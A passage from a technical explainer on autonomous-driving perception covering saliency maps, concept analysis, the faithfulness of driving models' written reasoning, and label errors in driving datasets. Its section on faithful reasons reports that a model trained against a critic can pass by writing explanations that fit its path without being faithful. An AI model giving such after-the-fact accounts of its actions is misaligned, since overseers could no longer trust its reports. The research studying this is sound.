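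The same gap undermines common cause analysis, which looks for a single weakness that could disable two supposedly independent safeguards. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If both fail on reflective strips, they can both miss the same person as often as once in 100 cases. Engineers would not find this shared weakness by inspecting the two networks.

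Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have executed. In ordinary software, it reveals untested branches, which may contain errors. A neural network executes practically all its code on every image, so a single photograph of an empty car park gives nearly full coverage. Researchers have proposed counting active units instead, because a unit that outputs zero resembles a branch not taken. But a set of daylight images could activate every unit without containing a single reflective strip. Testing every combination of active units is infeasible, because 1,000 units can be on or off in $2^{1000}$ combinations, about $10^{301}$.

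### Heat maps of the image

Explanation methods try to supply the missing translation. The most familiar ones produce saliency maps. In the simplest version, a program computes how much a score $s$, such as the score for "pedestrian", would change if pixel $x_i$ changed slightly:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

This takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, but the weights stay fixed. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, works on a deep layer, where the activations form a stack of coarse grids $A^k$. It averages the gradient of $s$ over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part, $\max(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The result, enlarged to the size of the photograph, shows roughly which areas raised the score.

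For the missed pedestrian, the first difficulty is choosing $s$. If the detector produced no well-placed candidate box, as often happened in Zlotnikov and colleagues' experiments, the engineers have no score at that spot to explain.

A map may also look plausible without reflecting what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change greatly. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this check, but the maps from guided backpropagation, which trace the edges of objects in the image, hardly changed. An engineer who sees a sharp outline of a pedestrian would conclude that the network had responded to the person, although a network with random weights would have given a similar picture. Even a map that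 passes the check can mislead, because the check only shows that the map depends on the weights.

Oh and Lee (2026) applied a heat-map method to driving in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*. They fine-tuned five vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, on videos of traffic accidents. The models had to choose whether to stop, slow down or keep the same speed. Oh and Lee then used a token activation map to estimate which parts of the image each generated word depended on, and compared those parts with the object that caused the accident. For words about the decision, the overlap was about 17% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 8% for the smaller InternVL2.5-1B.

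Such a low overlap could mean that the model ignored the cause of the accident or that the map marked the wrong place, and the map alone doesn't show which. Oh and Lee therefore hid parts of the video and recorded how often people and models changed their decisions. People did so mainly when the cause of the accident was hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decision in 46% of cases whether the mask covered the cause, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. InternVL2-2B did so in 41%, 37% and 39% of cases, respectively.

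Oh and Lee conclude that the models do not single out causes. The model also changes nearly half its decisions when a patch of background is removed, which suggests that it is unstable. This instability could hide a modest dependence on the cause, but it counts against using the model in a car, just as a failure to single out causes does.

### Concepts inside the network

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the output, but not which property of that part mattered. If it highlights a pedestrian's legs, the network may have used their shape, their colour or the reflective strips. *Concept analysis* tests whether the network's activations represent a human concept such as "leg". Engineers collect image patches with and without legs, record the activations of one layer for each patch, and fit a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier gives a direction $v$ in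 the space of activations that points towards "leg". If $h$ stands for the activations and $s$ for the pedestrian score, the derivative $\nabla_h s \cdot v$ is positive when a little more "leg" would raise the score.

This makes it partly possible to check a network against requirements again. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic and Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) added concept outputs to finished object detectors without altering them, then used logical rules to compare these outputs with the detections. One rule might be that a head belongs to a person. If the activations contain a head but the detector reports nobody, something has probably gone wrong. They found that violations of such rules could expose detection errors.

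However, a classifier can detect a concept that the network does not use. Information about legs may be present in layer 30 without affecting the final box. The derivative tests for such an effect, but only for small changes around one image. In addition, if every leg in the example patches stands on a pavement, the classifier may learn pavement as a shortcut, so that $v$ points to "pavement" instead of "leg".

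*Concept bottleneck models* are designed so that engineers can see how the answer uses each concept. The network first predicts a list of concepts chosen by people, and a simple second stage computes the answer from that list alone. A pedestrian detector might add 2 times "head", 3 times "legs" and 2 times "complete outline", subtract 3 and convert the result into a probability. For the person in reflective strips, suppose the first stage gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The result is −1.0 and the probability 0.27, so the detector misses the person. If an engineer sets "legs" to 1, as it should have been, the probability rises to 0.80. The engineer can then tell that the detector missed the person because the first stage did not recognise the legs.

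The engineer still cannot tell why the network did not recognise a concept such as legs, because an ordinary deep network computes the concept values. Annotators must also label every concept in the training images, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. The concept values can also carry information unrelated to their names. For the same dim shape, a network may learn to output "legs: 0.7" at a crossing and "legs: 0.3" in mid-road, because this improves the second stage's score. The engineer would think the difference was about legs, when it reflects where the shape is.

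*Sparse autoencoders* need no list of concepts in advance. They address the fact that one unit responds to many things by rewriting the activations $h$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ contains the amount of each, and the second term pushes most of those amounts to zero. People then look at the images that activate a direction strongly and give it a name, perhaps "bright stripe on dark cloth". For a safety engineer the attraction is that the dictionary might contain something nobody had thought to look for.

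Most published results on dictionary learning concern language models, and evidence on driving perception is thin. The method has known weaknesses that would matter for driving. The combination of dictionary features never reproduces the network's activations exactly, so the cause of a missed detection may be in the part it leaves out. Another training run can produce a different dictionary. A name chosen from the examples that activate a feature most strongly may fit weaker examples badly, and a pedestrian at night is likely to be a weak example.

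### Driving models that write down their reasons

Some recent driving systems produce text that seems to explain their actions without a separate explanation method. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images, writes a sentence such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead", and outputs a path for the car. Engineers call the text the model's *chain of thought*. *ORION* (2025), which introduced one such model, claims "surprising interpretability" for it based on example scenes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that in some designs the text and the path both come from the same visual features, so the text may explain the action after the fact without determining it.

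*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *functional* reasoning, which improves the driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can have either property without the other.

In Oh and Lee's experiment with accident videos, the text a model wrote changed its behaviour without faithfully explaining it. They trained two versions of each model, one of which wrote a passage of *counterfactual reasoning* before its decision, for instance that the accident would not have happened without a certain cause. With this passage, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 22% to 46% in scenes that called for stopping, but fell from 59% to 45% in scenes where it should have kept its speed. On ordinary videos without any accident, it chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25%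 without the passage. Reinforcement learning, further training that rewards good answers, did not remove this shift.

The version with counterfactual reasoning changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause of the accident was hidden and in 55% when an irrelevant object was hidden. If better insight into causes had produced this caution, hiding the cause should have changed the decision more often. Oh and Lee also inserted text into the input for ordinary videos. The model stopped or slowed down more often after harmless sentences (79%) than after sentences about hazards (72%). The training had apparently made the model more inclined to brake in general.

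A model that rarely swerves or turns could still score well on a standard benchmark, because most recorded driving is straight ahead and the model's average error stays low. Oh and Lee trained another pair of models on an existing driving dataset and looked at the scenes in which the human driver had moved at least half a metre sideways. The model with counterfactual reasoning also moved that far in 5.6% of these scenes, and the model without it did so in 18.9%.

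These were small, general-purpose models that chose among three actions. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) studied models that plan a path. They trained the models on about 50,000 recorded driving scenes with written reasoning, then left out one source of information at a time. They scored the models in a simulation in which the car follows its plan but other road users do not react.

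| What the model had or produced | Score over 3 seconds (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Images, text about the car's motion and route, written reasoning | 92.4 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.6 |
| No images and no written reasoning | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning, but no text about motion and route | 79.2 |

When Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the score was still 92.2. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, the planned path switched sides, but the text still correctly supported the original direction in every sample they inspected.

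They infer that reasoning is a by-product of planning. The case against a strong role for the text is good, but the table also gives reason to doubt the test. Like the usual distance from the human driver's path, the score barely changes when the planner has no camera images, so it may not fall even when the text has changed the path. It would be better to compare the paths directly.

### Editing the reasons and watching the path

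Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this for four published models. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, had the model compute its path from the edited version and measured the average distance from the original path. In one edit they deleted the text, and in another they had a language model rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" became "nudge right". Because any change of wording might disturb the output a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they divided the result by the change they got from blanking the cameras.

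Separately, they checked how often the unedited path ended on the side that the text had announced.

| Model and dataset | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | −1% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
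| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text predicts the path well, but the meaning of the text has little influence on the path. Deleting the text disturbs the model more than reversing its meaning. Most likely, the images and the driving instruction determine both the text and the path. Alpamayo-1.5, an open model from the chip maker NVIDIA, shows the opposite pattern. It drives much the same without any text, but false text pulls it off course. Its own statements about left and right match its path no better than chance.

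Both results need qualifying. Blanking all cameras is a drastic intervention, so a small percentage of its effect can still be a large movement. For Alpamayo-1.5, the rewritten decision shifted the end of the path by about 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane if the shift is sideways. The chance-level result may partly come from how direction was measured. For example, on a road that bends right, a car that steers slightly left around a parked lorry still ends up to the right of where it started.

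Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, took account of the bend. They collected 150 texts from Alpamayo 1.5 with the corresponding paths and had people judge them, with one person doing most of the labelling. Fifty texts were unusable, 43 because they misdescribed the scene, for example by placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. Of the texts about following another vehicle, 40 of 52 were usable, compared with only 16 of 42 about changing lanes. The path matched the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100 usable texts. This is a higher share than Manalu and colleagues found, but Yu and colleagues included braking and lane keeping and chose their scenes for variety.

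Other experiments give conflicting results on whether Alpamayo's text affects its driving at all. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory versions and saw no change in its path, but they tested only one scene. *VLADriveBench* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the text does influence Alpamayo 1.5's actions but has no causal role in ORION's. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulator whose images differ from Alpamayo's training data. They caution that this probably weakened the model's vision and made the text seem more influential than it is.

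The results of Manalu and colleagues and of *VLADriveBench* are consistent with how the models work. ORION compresses its reasoning into a single planning vector, in which the content of a sentence can easily get lost. Alpamayo's path generator has access to both the visual features and the stored internal representation of the text. Its developers also trained version 1.5 to make its text and actions consistent. The text's influence thus seems to depend on each model's design and training, so a manufacturer would have to measure it for its own model.

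A model might still interpret the scene correctly even if its planned path does not depend on its text. Chembu and colleagues tested this with 7,285 questions about cause and effect, such as whether the car would have kept going if the light had been red. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. ORION answered 57% correctly, but its explanations scored only 0.19 out of 2 when graded by language models. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions was almost uncorrelated with accuracy of the planned path (−0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could be between about −0.6 and 0.5, so this result alone cannot establish that the models' language and driving abilities are unrelated.

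### Training for faithful reasons

Foutter and colleagues give an exact definition of what a faithful model would have to do. Let $z$ be the decision at the end of the written reasoning, $o$ the observed scene and $a$ the action. Then, for any substitute decision $z'$,

$$P(a \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z'), o) = P(a \mid z').$$

If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, and the planner must not be able to recover the original plan from the image. Taken literally, this condition is too strict, because the planner could not use the image to plot its path, and the words "turn right" do not give the radius of the bend. A usable standard would have to let the image supply the geometry while the text alone determines the manoeuvre.

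Foutter and colleagues use a weaker condition for training. A second model, the critic, checks whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. Reinforcement learning then rewards the driving model for passing these checks. Faithfulness, as approximated by this method, was 4% higher than with a leading method that aligns text and action, and 18% higher than with training on path error alone, while driving quality was similar. The model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare, artificially edited scenes.

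They prove that a faithful model always passes these checks, but point out that a model can also pass without being faithful. It could compute its path directly from the image and then write a coherent explanation that fits the path. Training against a critic may even encourage this, because the model can earn the same reward by improving the explanation as by tying the path more closely to it.

Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general-purpose models they were built on. Training for driving had lowered accuracy on causal questions by 2 to 34 percentage points. Accuracy fell most when the training reward tied the reasoning to recorded paths, and least when the reward was based on independent grading of the answers.

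### Readable by design, or explained afterwards?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that decisions with serious consequences should rely on interpretable models, whose actual reasoning people can follow, rather than on after-the-fact explanations of opaque networks. An explanation that agreed with the network in every case would be as complicated as the network. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate, especially when the input consists of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.

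Pixels are not quantities of that kind, which gives defenders of opaque networks their best argument. Willers and colleagues call the complexity of deep networks a double-edged sword because it makes them incomprehensible but also lets them handle tasks that nobody can specify. On this view, engineers should keep the more capable detector, use explanations where they help and rely on testing for the rest.

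The loss of accuracy has been measured for some tasks, though not for pedestrian detection. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) compared concept bottlenecks with ordinary networks. In grading knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. In identifying bird species, the ordinary network misclassified about 17.5% of images, a bottleneck trained as a whole about 20%, and one with separately trained stages about 24%. The separately trained version is easier to trust because training the second stage cannot alter its concepts.

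If the miss rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, a detector would miss 25 more people in a test with 1,000 pedestrians. That increase is hard to justify for the sake of readable reasons, unless those reasons lead to repairs that prevent more than 25 misses. Nobody seems to have measured this trade-off for a driving detector. Rudin's objection to explanations is sound, but her remedy solves only part of the problem in vision, because even a bottleneck model is opaque between the pixels and the concepts.

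Some driving planners explain their choices in a structured form. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) notes that free-form explanations are readable but difficult to turn into constraints that a machine can check. Its model instead fills in fixed fields, and a rule-based program checks whether they agree with the chosen manoeuvre. This makes contradictions easy to detect, but a wrong entry still passes if it agrees with a wrong manoeuvre.

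### A lead for debugging or evidence for safety

How good an explanation has to be depends on what engineers do with it. In debugging, it only has to suggest a cause they can test. Suppose a heat map of the missed pedestrian is bright on the reflective strips. The engineers can film the same person on the same road with and without the strips. If the detector misses the person only when the strips are worn, they have found a triggering condition and can add such images to the training data. If the strips make no difference, the test has taken only an afternoon, so even a method that is right one time in three would be well worth having.

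Evidence for safety has to support a general claim, for instance that the detector does not depend on a pedestrian crossing to find people anywhere in its operational design domain. An explanation for one image is weak evidence about the next. Even if engineers check 200 explanations and find them all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a planner that makes ten decisions a second could produce up to 540 false explanations an hour. The explanations also apply only to the network that engineers examined, and a retrained version may fail differently, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

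A mismatch between text and path is likewise a useful warning, and a runtime monitor can check for one while the car drives. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted a sound text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched one. But 2 unsafe paths in 74 is far too many for a driverless car, and the comparison leaves out the one-third of texts that were unsound.

The most reliable results came from interventions, such as hiding the cause of an accident, reversing a sentence or mirroring the car's past movement. Engineers can run these experiments without reading the network's reasons, and can include the results in a safety argument with a sample size and an error margin. For the person in reflective strips, the paired recordings would be the evidence, even if the heat map that suggested them was wrong. Those recordings would cover reflective strips but not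 triggering conditions that nobody has suspected yet.

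## How many labels in driving datasets are wrong, and how do the errors arise?

Paired recordings of a pedestrian with and without reflective strips are useful only if someone has correctly recorded where the pedestrian was. The engineers can do this themselves in a small experiment, but for the tens of thousands of objects in a training or test set, they depend on *annotators*, people who look at the images and draw a box around each object. Annotators make errors, but estimates of how many vary greatly with the definition of an error.

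### Five kinds of label error

A label can be *missing*. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a motorcycle that was close to a test car but visible for less than a second between other vehicles. Both the annotators and the developer's own auditors overlooked it. A label can also be *spurious*, such as a "pedestrian" box around a life-size figure on an advertising board, or *misplaced*, such as a box a metre ahead of the lorry it should enclose. It can have the *wrong class*, as when an annotator marks a van as a car or a cyclist as a pedestrian. In a video, labels can also be *inconsistent over time*. In one example from Kang and colleagues, a car following the test vehicle had no box in the first frame but had one afterwards.

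The same team, from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute, searched the 46 validation scenes of a dataset published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. They found errors in 32 of them, although a leading commercial vendor had supplied the labels. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the test car. The team gave up counting individual errors because there were so many. This 2022 figure shows that errors were widespread in one dataset, but a scene with one unlabelled car counts the same as a scene with thirty. To get a rate per object, somebody has to relabel the images more carefully and compare the two sets of labels.

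### Labelling KITTI and Cityscapes again

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) did this for four widely used datasets. Two contain everyday photographs, and the other two, KITTI and Cityscapes, contain street scenes. KITTI dates from 2012 and has 7,481 images with public labels. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images.

The team divided the work into small tasks. Annotators first went through each image one class at a time, looking only for cyclists, for example, and put a point on everything that might belong to the class. Three annotators did this in turn, and each could see and add to the existing points. Next, one annotator drew a tight box around each marked object and a second checked it. At least 11 annotators then chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve". Their answers form a *soft label*, which gives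 a probability for each class. If nine of 11 annotators choose "car" and two choose "van", the soft label is 0.82 for car and 0.18 for van. Finally, the team collected more votes on ambiguous objects, corrected for people's tendency to accept a suggested class, and had experts remove duplicate boxes.

Annotators in India spent 5,000 hours on the four datasets, at €4.50 an hour. Once somebody had marked an object in KITTI, annotators spent about 33 seconds on it. Two people each spent roughly 7 seconds on the box, and eleven votes on the class took 18 seconds in total.

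In KITTI, the number of objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348 (60%), and the number of pedestrians rose from 4,487 to 7,381. In Cityscapes, the total rose from 62,649 to 65,856 (5%). The new totals include only objects for which one class had a probability above one half.

Relabeling the Cityscapes validation images increased the total number of labeled objects by only 2%, but the number of bicycles rose by 59% and the number of cars fell by 13%. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the drop in cars to objects on which no class won a majority. The comparison excludes group labels, such as one label for a row of parked bicycles, so some of the additional bicycles had been labeled in the original but not counted.

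To check whether the new labels were better, experts went through 600 KITTI images and counted every visible object. Of these objects, 41.5% had no label in the original dataset and 11.6% had none in the new one. In the Cityscapes validation images, the shares were 11.1% and 3.8%.

### From 57% to 2.4%

Penquitt and colleagues then compared the old labels with the new ones, measuring the overlap between boxes as intersection over union. They call an object missing if its new box overlaps every original box by 0.1 or less. If the overlap is between 0.1 and 0.5, they call the original box misplaced. If two boxes overlap by more than 0.7 but have different classes, they record a wrong class.

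They report two counts. The loose count includes every object whose most likely class has a probability of at least 0.5. The strict count requires a probability of at least 0.8 and a height of at least 40 pixels. The percentages below are relative to the number of original labels.

| Error | KITTI, loose | KITTI, strict | Cityscapes validation, loose | Cityscapes validation, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
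| Missing | 22,710 (57.4%) | 961 (2.4%) | 1,242 (12.2%) | 483 (4.7%) |
| Misplaced | 7,167 (18.1%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 1,255 (12.3%) | 571 (5.6%) |
| Wrong class | 1,026 (2.6%) | 479 (1.2%) | 64 (0.6%) | 42 (0.4%) |

The figure of 57.4% means that for every 100 labeled objects in KITTI, the new annotators found another 57 without a label. It is not the share of KITTI's labels that are wrong.

For Cityscapes as a whole, missing labels come to 8.4% in the loose count and 3.6% in the strict one. The table covers only the validation images because the team labelled those from scratch. In the training images, annotators kept the original boxes and only added objects, so they could not find spurious boxes and missed most misplaced ones. The loose count of misplaced boxes in the training images is only 2.2%.

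The count of missing objects in KITTI is 96% lower in the strict version than in the loose one. The detailed results show how much each restriction contributes to this difference.

| Missing KITTI objects included | Number | Relative to original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 0.5 (loose count) | 22,710 | 57.4% |
| Probability of at least 0.8 | 13,105 | 33.1% |
| Probability of at least 0.5, outside "don't care" regions | 6,650 | 16.8% |
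| Probability of at least 0.5, at least 40 pixels tall | 1,179 | 3.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.8, at least 40 pixels tall (strict count) | 961 | 2.4% |
| Strict count, outside "don't care" regions | 397 | 1.0% |

The "don't care" regions are parts of the image where KITTI's creators deliberately left objects unlabelled, and KITTI's scoring ignores detections there. These regions contain 71% of the missing objects, so most of the missing labels are deliberate omissions rather than oversights.

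The error count depends most on the minimum object size. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 31 metres. A car braking hard, at 8 m/s², needs the same distance to stop from 80 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. The strict count, with its 40-pixel limit, covers the people who are most urgent to detect for a vehicle that drives at 40 km/h in town and can stop within 8 metres. On a country road, it leaves out people the car would have to detect in time. With a limit of 25 pixels, the height of the same adult at about 49 metres, the count is 4,530, or 11.4%. Which error rate is appropriate for KITTI depends on how far ahead the vehicle has to see.

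Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing labels are the main source of error in all four datasets. That is hard to reconcile with their strict count, in which misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones by more than two to one in KITTI and slightly in the Cityscapes validation images. For large, clearly recognisable objects, inaccurate boxes seem to be at least as common as missing ones.

However, the comparison sometimes records a missing box as a misplaced one. In a row of parked cars, the box a forgotten car should have had often overlaps its neighbour's box by more than 0.1. Different drawing conventions can also lead to recorded errors. Suppose a parked car hides all but the top 45% of a pedestrian. If one annotator draws a box around the visible part and another around the whole person, the boxes overlap by 0.45. The comparison records an error, although both annotators did what they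 thought was right.

Spurious labels are less common. In KITTI, 849 original boxes had no counterpart among the new ones. Reviewers examined them all and rejected 255, or 0.6% of the original labels. The other 594 marked real objects that the new annotators had missed. In the Cityscapes validation images, reviewers rejected 212 boxes, or 2.1%.

The new procedure did not measurably improve the choice of class. When experts checked samples of KITTI labels, they judged the class wrong in 3.4% of the original labels and 3.5% of the new ones, with a margin of error of more than two percentage points either way. Asking three people in turn to find objects helped much more than asking eleven people to name them.

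### Boxes displaced by the lidar scan

Some misplaced boxes look correct to the person who draws them. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, so it measures different directions at different moments. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a vehicle moves 3 metres during one scan. Most driving datasets nevertheless assign all boxes in a scan to a single reference time.

Suppose the laser hits a lorry 30 milliseconds after the reference time. An annotator who fits the box tightly around the lidar points puts it where the lorry was at that later moment. If the lorry is travelling at 30 m/s, the box is 0.9 metres too far ahead. The box encloses every point, so a second annotator checking it against the same points would approve it.

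In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) looked for this error in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and in a proprietary dataset. Several of the researchers work for the truck maker Traton. They took ten sequences from each dataset and estimated where the boxes should have been. Their method assumes that a vehicle's acceleration and rate of turn stay constant from one labelled frame to the next, and uses the estimated motion to shift each lidar point to where it would have been at the reference time. A search algorithm then adjusts the motion and the boxes together so that the boxes contain as many shifted points as possible and the points lie close to the sides of the boxes.

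The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the corrected ones. The errors were mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed, as expected if timing caused them. They did not grow with distance from the test car. The direction of the error also matched the timing of the scans. In Argoverse 2, the lidar points come from up to 100 milliseconds after the reference time, and the boxes tended to be too far forward. In the other two datasets, the lidar scanned the busier side of the road before the reference time, and the boxes tended to be too far back.

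Timing probably does not explain all of the error. In TruckScenes, a lidar point is at most 50 milliseconds away from the reference time. At 13.6 m/s, the average speed of the moving objects, an object travels no more than 0.7 metres in that time. The standard deviation of the error along the direction of travel was larger, at about 0.85 metres. The rest may come from imprecisely drawn boxes or from mistakes in the correction. Nobody measured the true positions, so Justo Miro and colleagues could only compare the original boxes with their own estimates.

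The ten Argoverse 2 sequences had the fastest traffic, so the error is larger in them than in the dataset as a whole. It is harder to find out how common the error is in other datasets, because most lack the necessary information, such as the capture time of each lidar point.

### Mistakes, ambiguous images and vague instructions

An annotator who overlooks a clearly visible motorcycle between other vehicles has made a mistake that a second look would correct. If a distant vehicle could equally well be a car or a van, more attention doesn't help, because the image does not contain the answer. When a person is riding a scooter, everyone can see what is there, but somebody has to decide whether to count the rider as a pedestrian.

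Repeated voting identifies many of the mistakes. If eleven people all say that an unlabeled object is a motorcycle, the missing label was almost certainly an oversight. If six choose "car" and five choose "van", the image may be ambiguous, or the people may disagree about what a van is. The votes look the same in both cases, but a better camera would help with ambiguous images, while disagreement about the term calls for a better definition.

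The KITTI results suggest that ambiguity mainly affects small objects. In the loose count, 42% of all missing objects had a probability below 0.8, compared with 18% of those at least 40 pixels tall. Only 30 of about 65,700 boxes had exact ties between classes, and these typically involved small or partly hidden objects or similar classes such as car and van.

Some of the apparent errors in KITTI may come from a change in labelling rules. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling policy for KITTI, so they wrote their own after studying the existing labels. The number of people labelled as sitting then rose from 222 to 1,030. Many of the added people had probably been overlooked or were in "don't care" regions, but the new annotators may also have used a broader definition of sitting. A change in rules is less likely to explain the apparent errors in Cityscapes, because the team could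 follow that dataset's official instructions.

Even detailed labelling instructions leave gaps. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with people in the industry about these instructions (RE stands for requirements engineering, or working out what a system has to do). One example of a gap was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Interviewees said that each rule for an unusual case tends to raise further exceptions, and that instructions cannot be both short and complete. Teams often discover a gap only after annotators have started work. When they change the rule, the same kind of object has different labels in earlier and later batches unless someone corrects the earlier ones.

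### What gets lost between carmaker and annotator

Carmakers often buy labels rather than produce them. A carmaker may order a perception system from a supplier, which hires an annotation company. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong along this chain, using 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research organisations in Europe, including the UK. The companies were one carmaker, three direct suppliers to carmakers and two firms further down the chain. Both papers by Saeeda's team list the same participants, so they are one body of evidence.

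The team grouped the interviewees' remarks into 64 topics, dropped those that came up three times or fewer and arrived at 18 types of error.

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | missing attributes; no feedback loop; privacy and compliance gaps; missing rare cases; biased selection of data; unsynchronised or badly calibrated sensors |
| Accuracy | wrong class; inaccurate boxes; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; labelling biased by habit or by tools |
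| Consistency | disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators who do not know the purpose; poor hand-offs between teams; too little review and logging; no common standards; labels that do not line up between sensors |

Only some items on the list are label errors. Others, such as a missing feedback loop or a lack of standards, are reasons errors occur or remain undetected. "Insufficient guidance" and "ambiguous instructions" also overlap so much that many complaints would fit either. The list is therefore more useful for investigating how a bad label arose than for estimating how many bad labels there are. Four practitioners who reviewed the list saw it in much the same way, and one compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers use.

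The interviews contain no error rates, but they do show how a sensible request can lead to wrong labels. One interviewee reported that annotators had interpreted "relevant" pedestrians differently because the instructions didn't define the term. Suppose a carmaker needs data for emergency braking and asks for boxes around all "relevant" pedestrians, meaning anyone who could step into the road within a few seconds. If the supplier passes on the request without that explanation, an annotator who has never heard of the braking system might leave out a woman waiting at a bus stop because she is standing still.

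One researcher interviewed said that carmakers' requirements may reach annotators indirectly, and incomplete or altered. Inside a company, colleagues may agree on details in a meeting and never write them down. Another interviewee had worked with a list of classes from the United States that did not include trams. Too much detail also causes trouble. An expert at an annotation company said that "annotators should not have to read 140 pages" and that the company often rewrites its clients' instructions. Rewriting may make the instructions clearer, but it can also change their meaning.

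Interviewees from the annotation company complained that projects often had no feedback loop, so annotators kept repeating the same mistake. Annotation companies have an interest in blaming their clients' instructions, but university researchers and the carmaker's own staff described similar problems.

Budgets and deadlines make errors harder to catch. One interviewee in *RE for AI in Practice* reported that a team had cut manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. If a misunderstood rule affects 20 labels scattered through a large batch, a random check of 10% will miss all of them about 12% of the time, and a check of 5% will miss all of them about 36% of the time. Another interviewee said that correcting errors caused by tight budgets had cost three times as much as labelling the data properly would have. Saeeda and colleagues also heard of a project that kept no record of which batch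 followed which version of the rules, so if a rule turned out to be wrong, nobody would know which labels to correct.

### Company data and auto-labels

Carmakers and their suppliers train their networks largely on data that outsiders cannot inspect, so evidence about label errors in this data is limited. Kang and colleagues exhaustively checked one 15-second scene from an internal dataset and found 24 road users that the vendor's annotators had never drawn a box around. One scene cannot establish a rate for the whole dataset, but it shows that a professional vendor can miss many road users in a short stretch of driving. In the proprietary data examined by Justo Miro and colleagues, the label error along the direction of travel had a standard deviation of about 0.72 metres, between the values for the two public datasets.

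Company data could be better than public data, since companies can pay for audits and have more reason to correct errors that affect their products. Kang and colleagues' organisation employed expert auditors but found it too expensive to check everything, so it developed software to choose what they should check. The interviews describe similar limits elsewhere. These sources do not support the assumption that proprietary labels are free of the problems in KITTI or Cityscapes, but they also do not show that the error rates are the same.

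An *auto-label* is a label that an algorithm produces, with or without a person checking it. Often a program proposes boxes and an annotator accepts, corrects or deletes them. This saves time, but one expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said that annotators trusted the tools too much and simply approved their proposals. Interviewees also mentioned incomplete proposals and large general-purpose networks that missed rare objects. These individual observations don't show how often such errors remain in the finished labels.

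The closest measurement comes from the re-annotation study by Penquitt and colleagues, in which people instead of a program suggested the classes. For a small sample of objects, they collected votes with and without a suggested class. In Cityscapes, the suggestion raised the average probability of the suggested class by 6.1 percentage points. The increase was 16.8 points for kitchen objects in everyday photographs, while in KITTI there was no such effect. Suggestions can therefore influence annotators considerably, though annotators do not follow them blindly.

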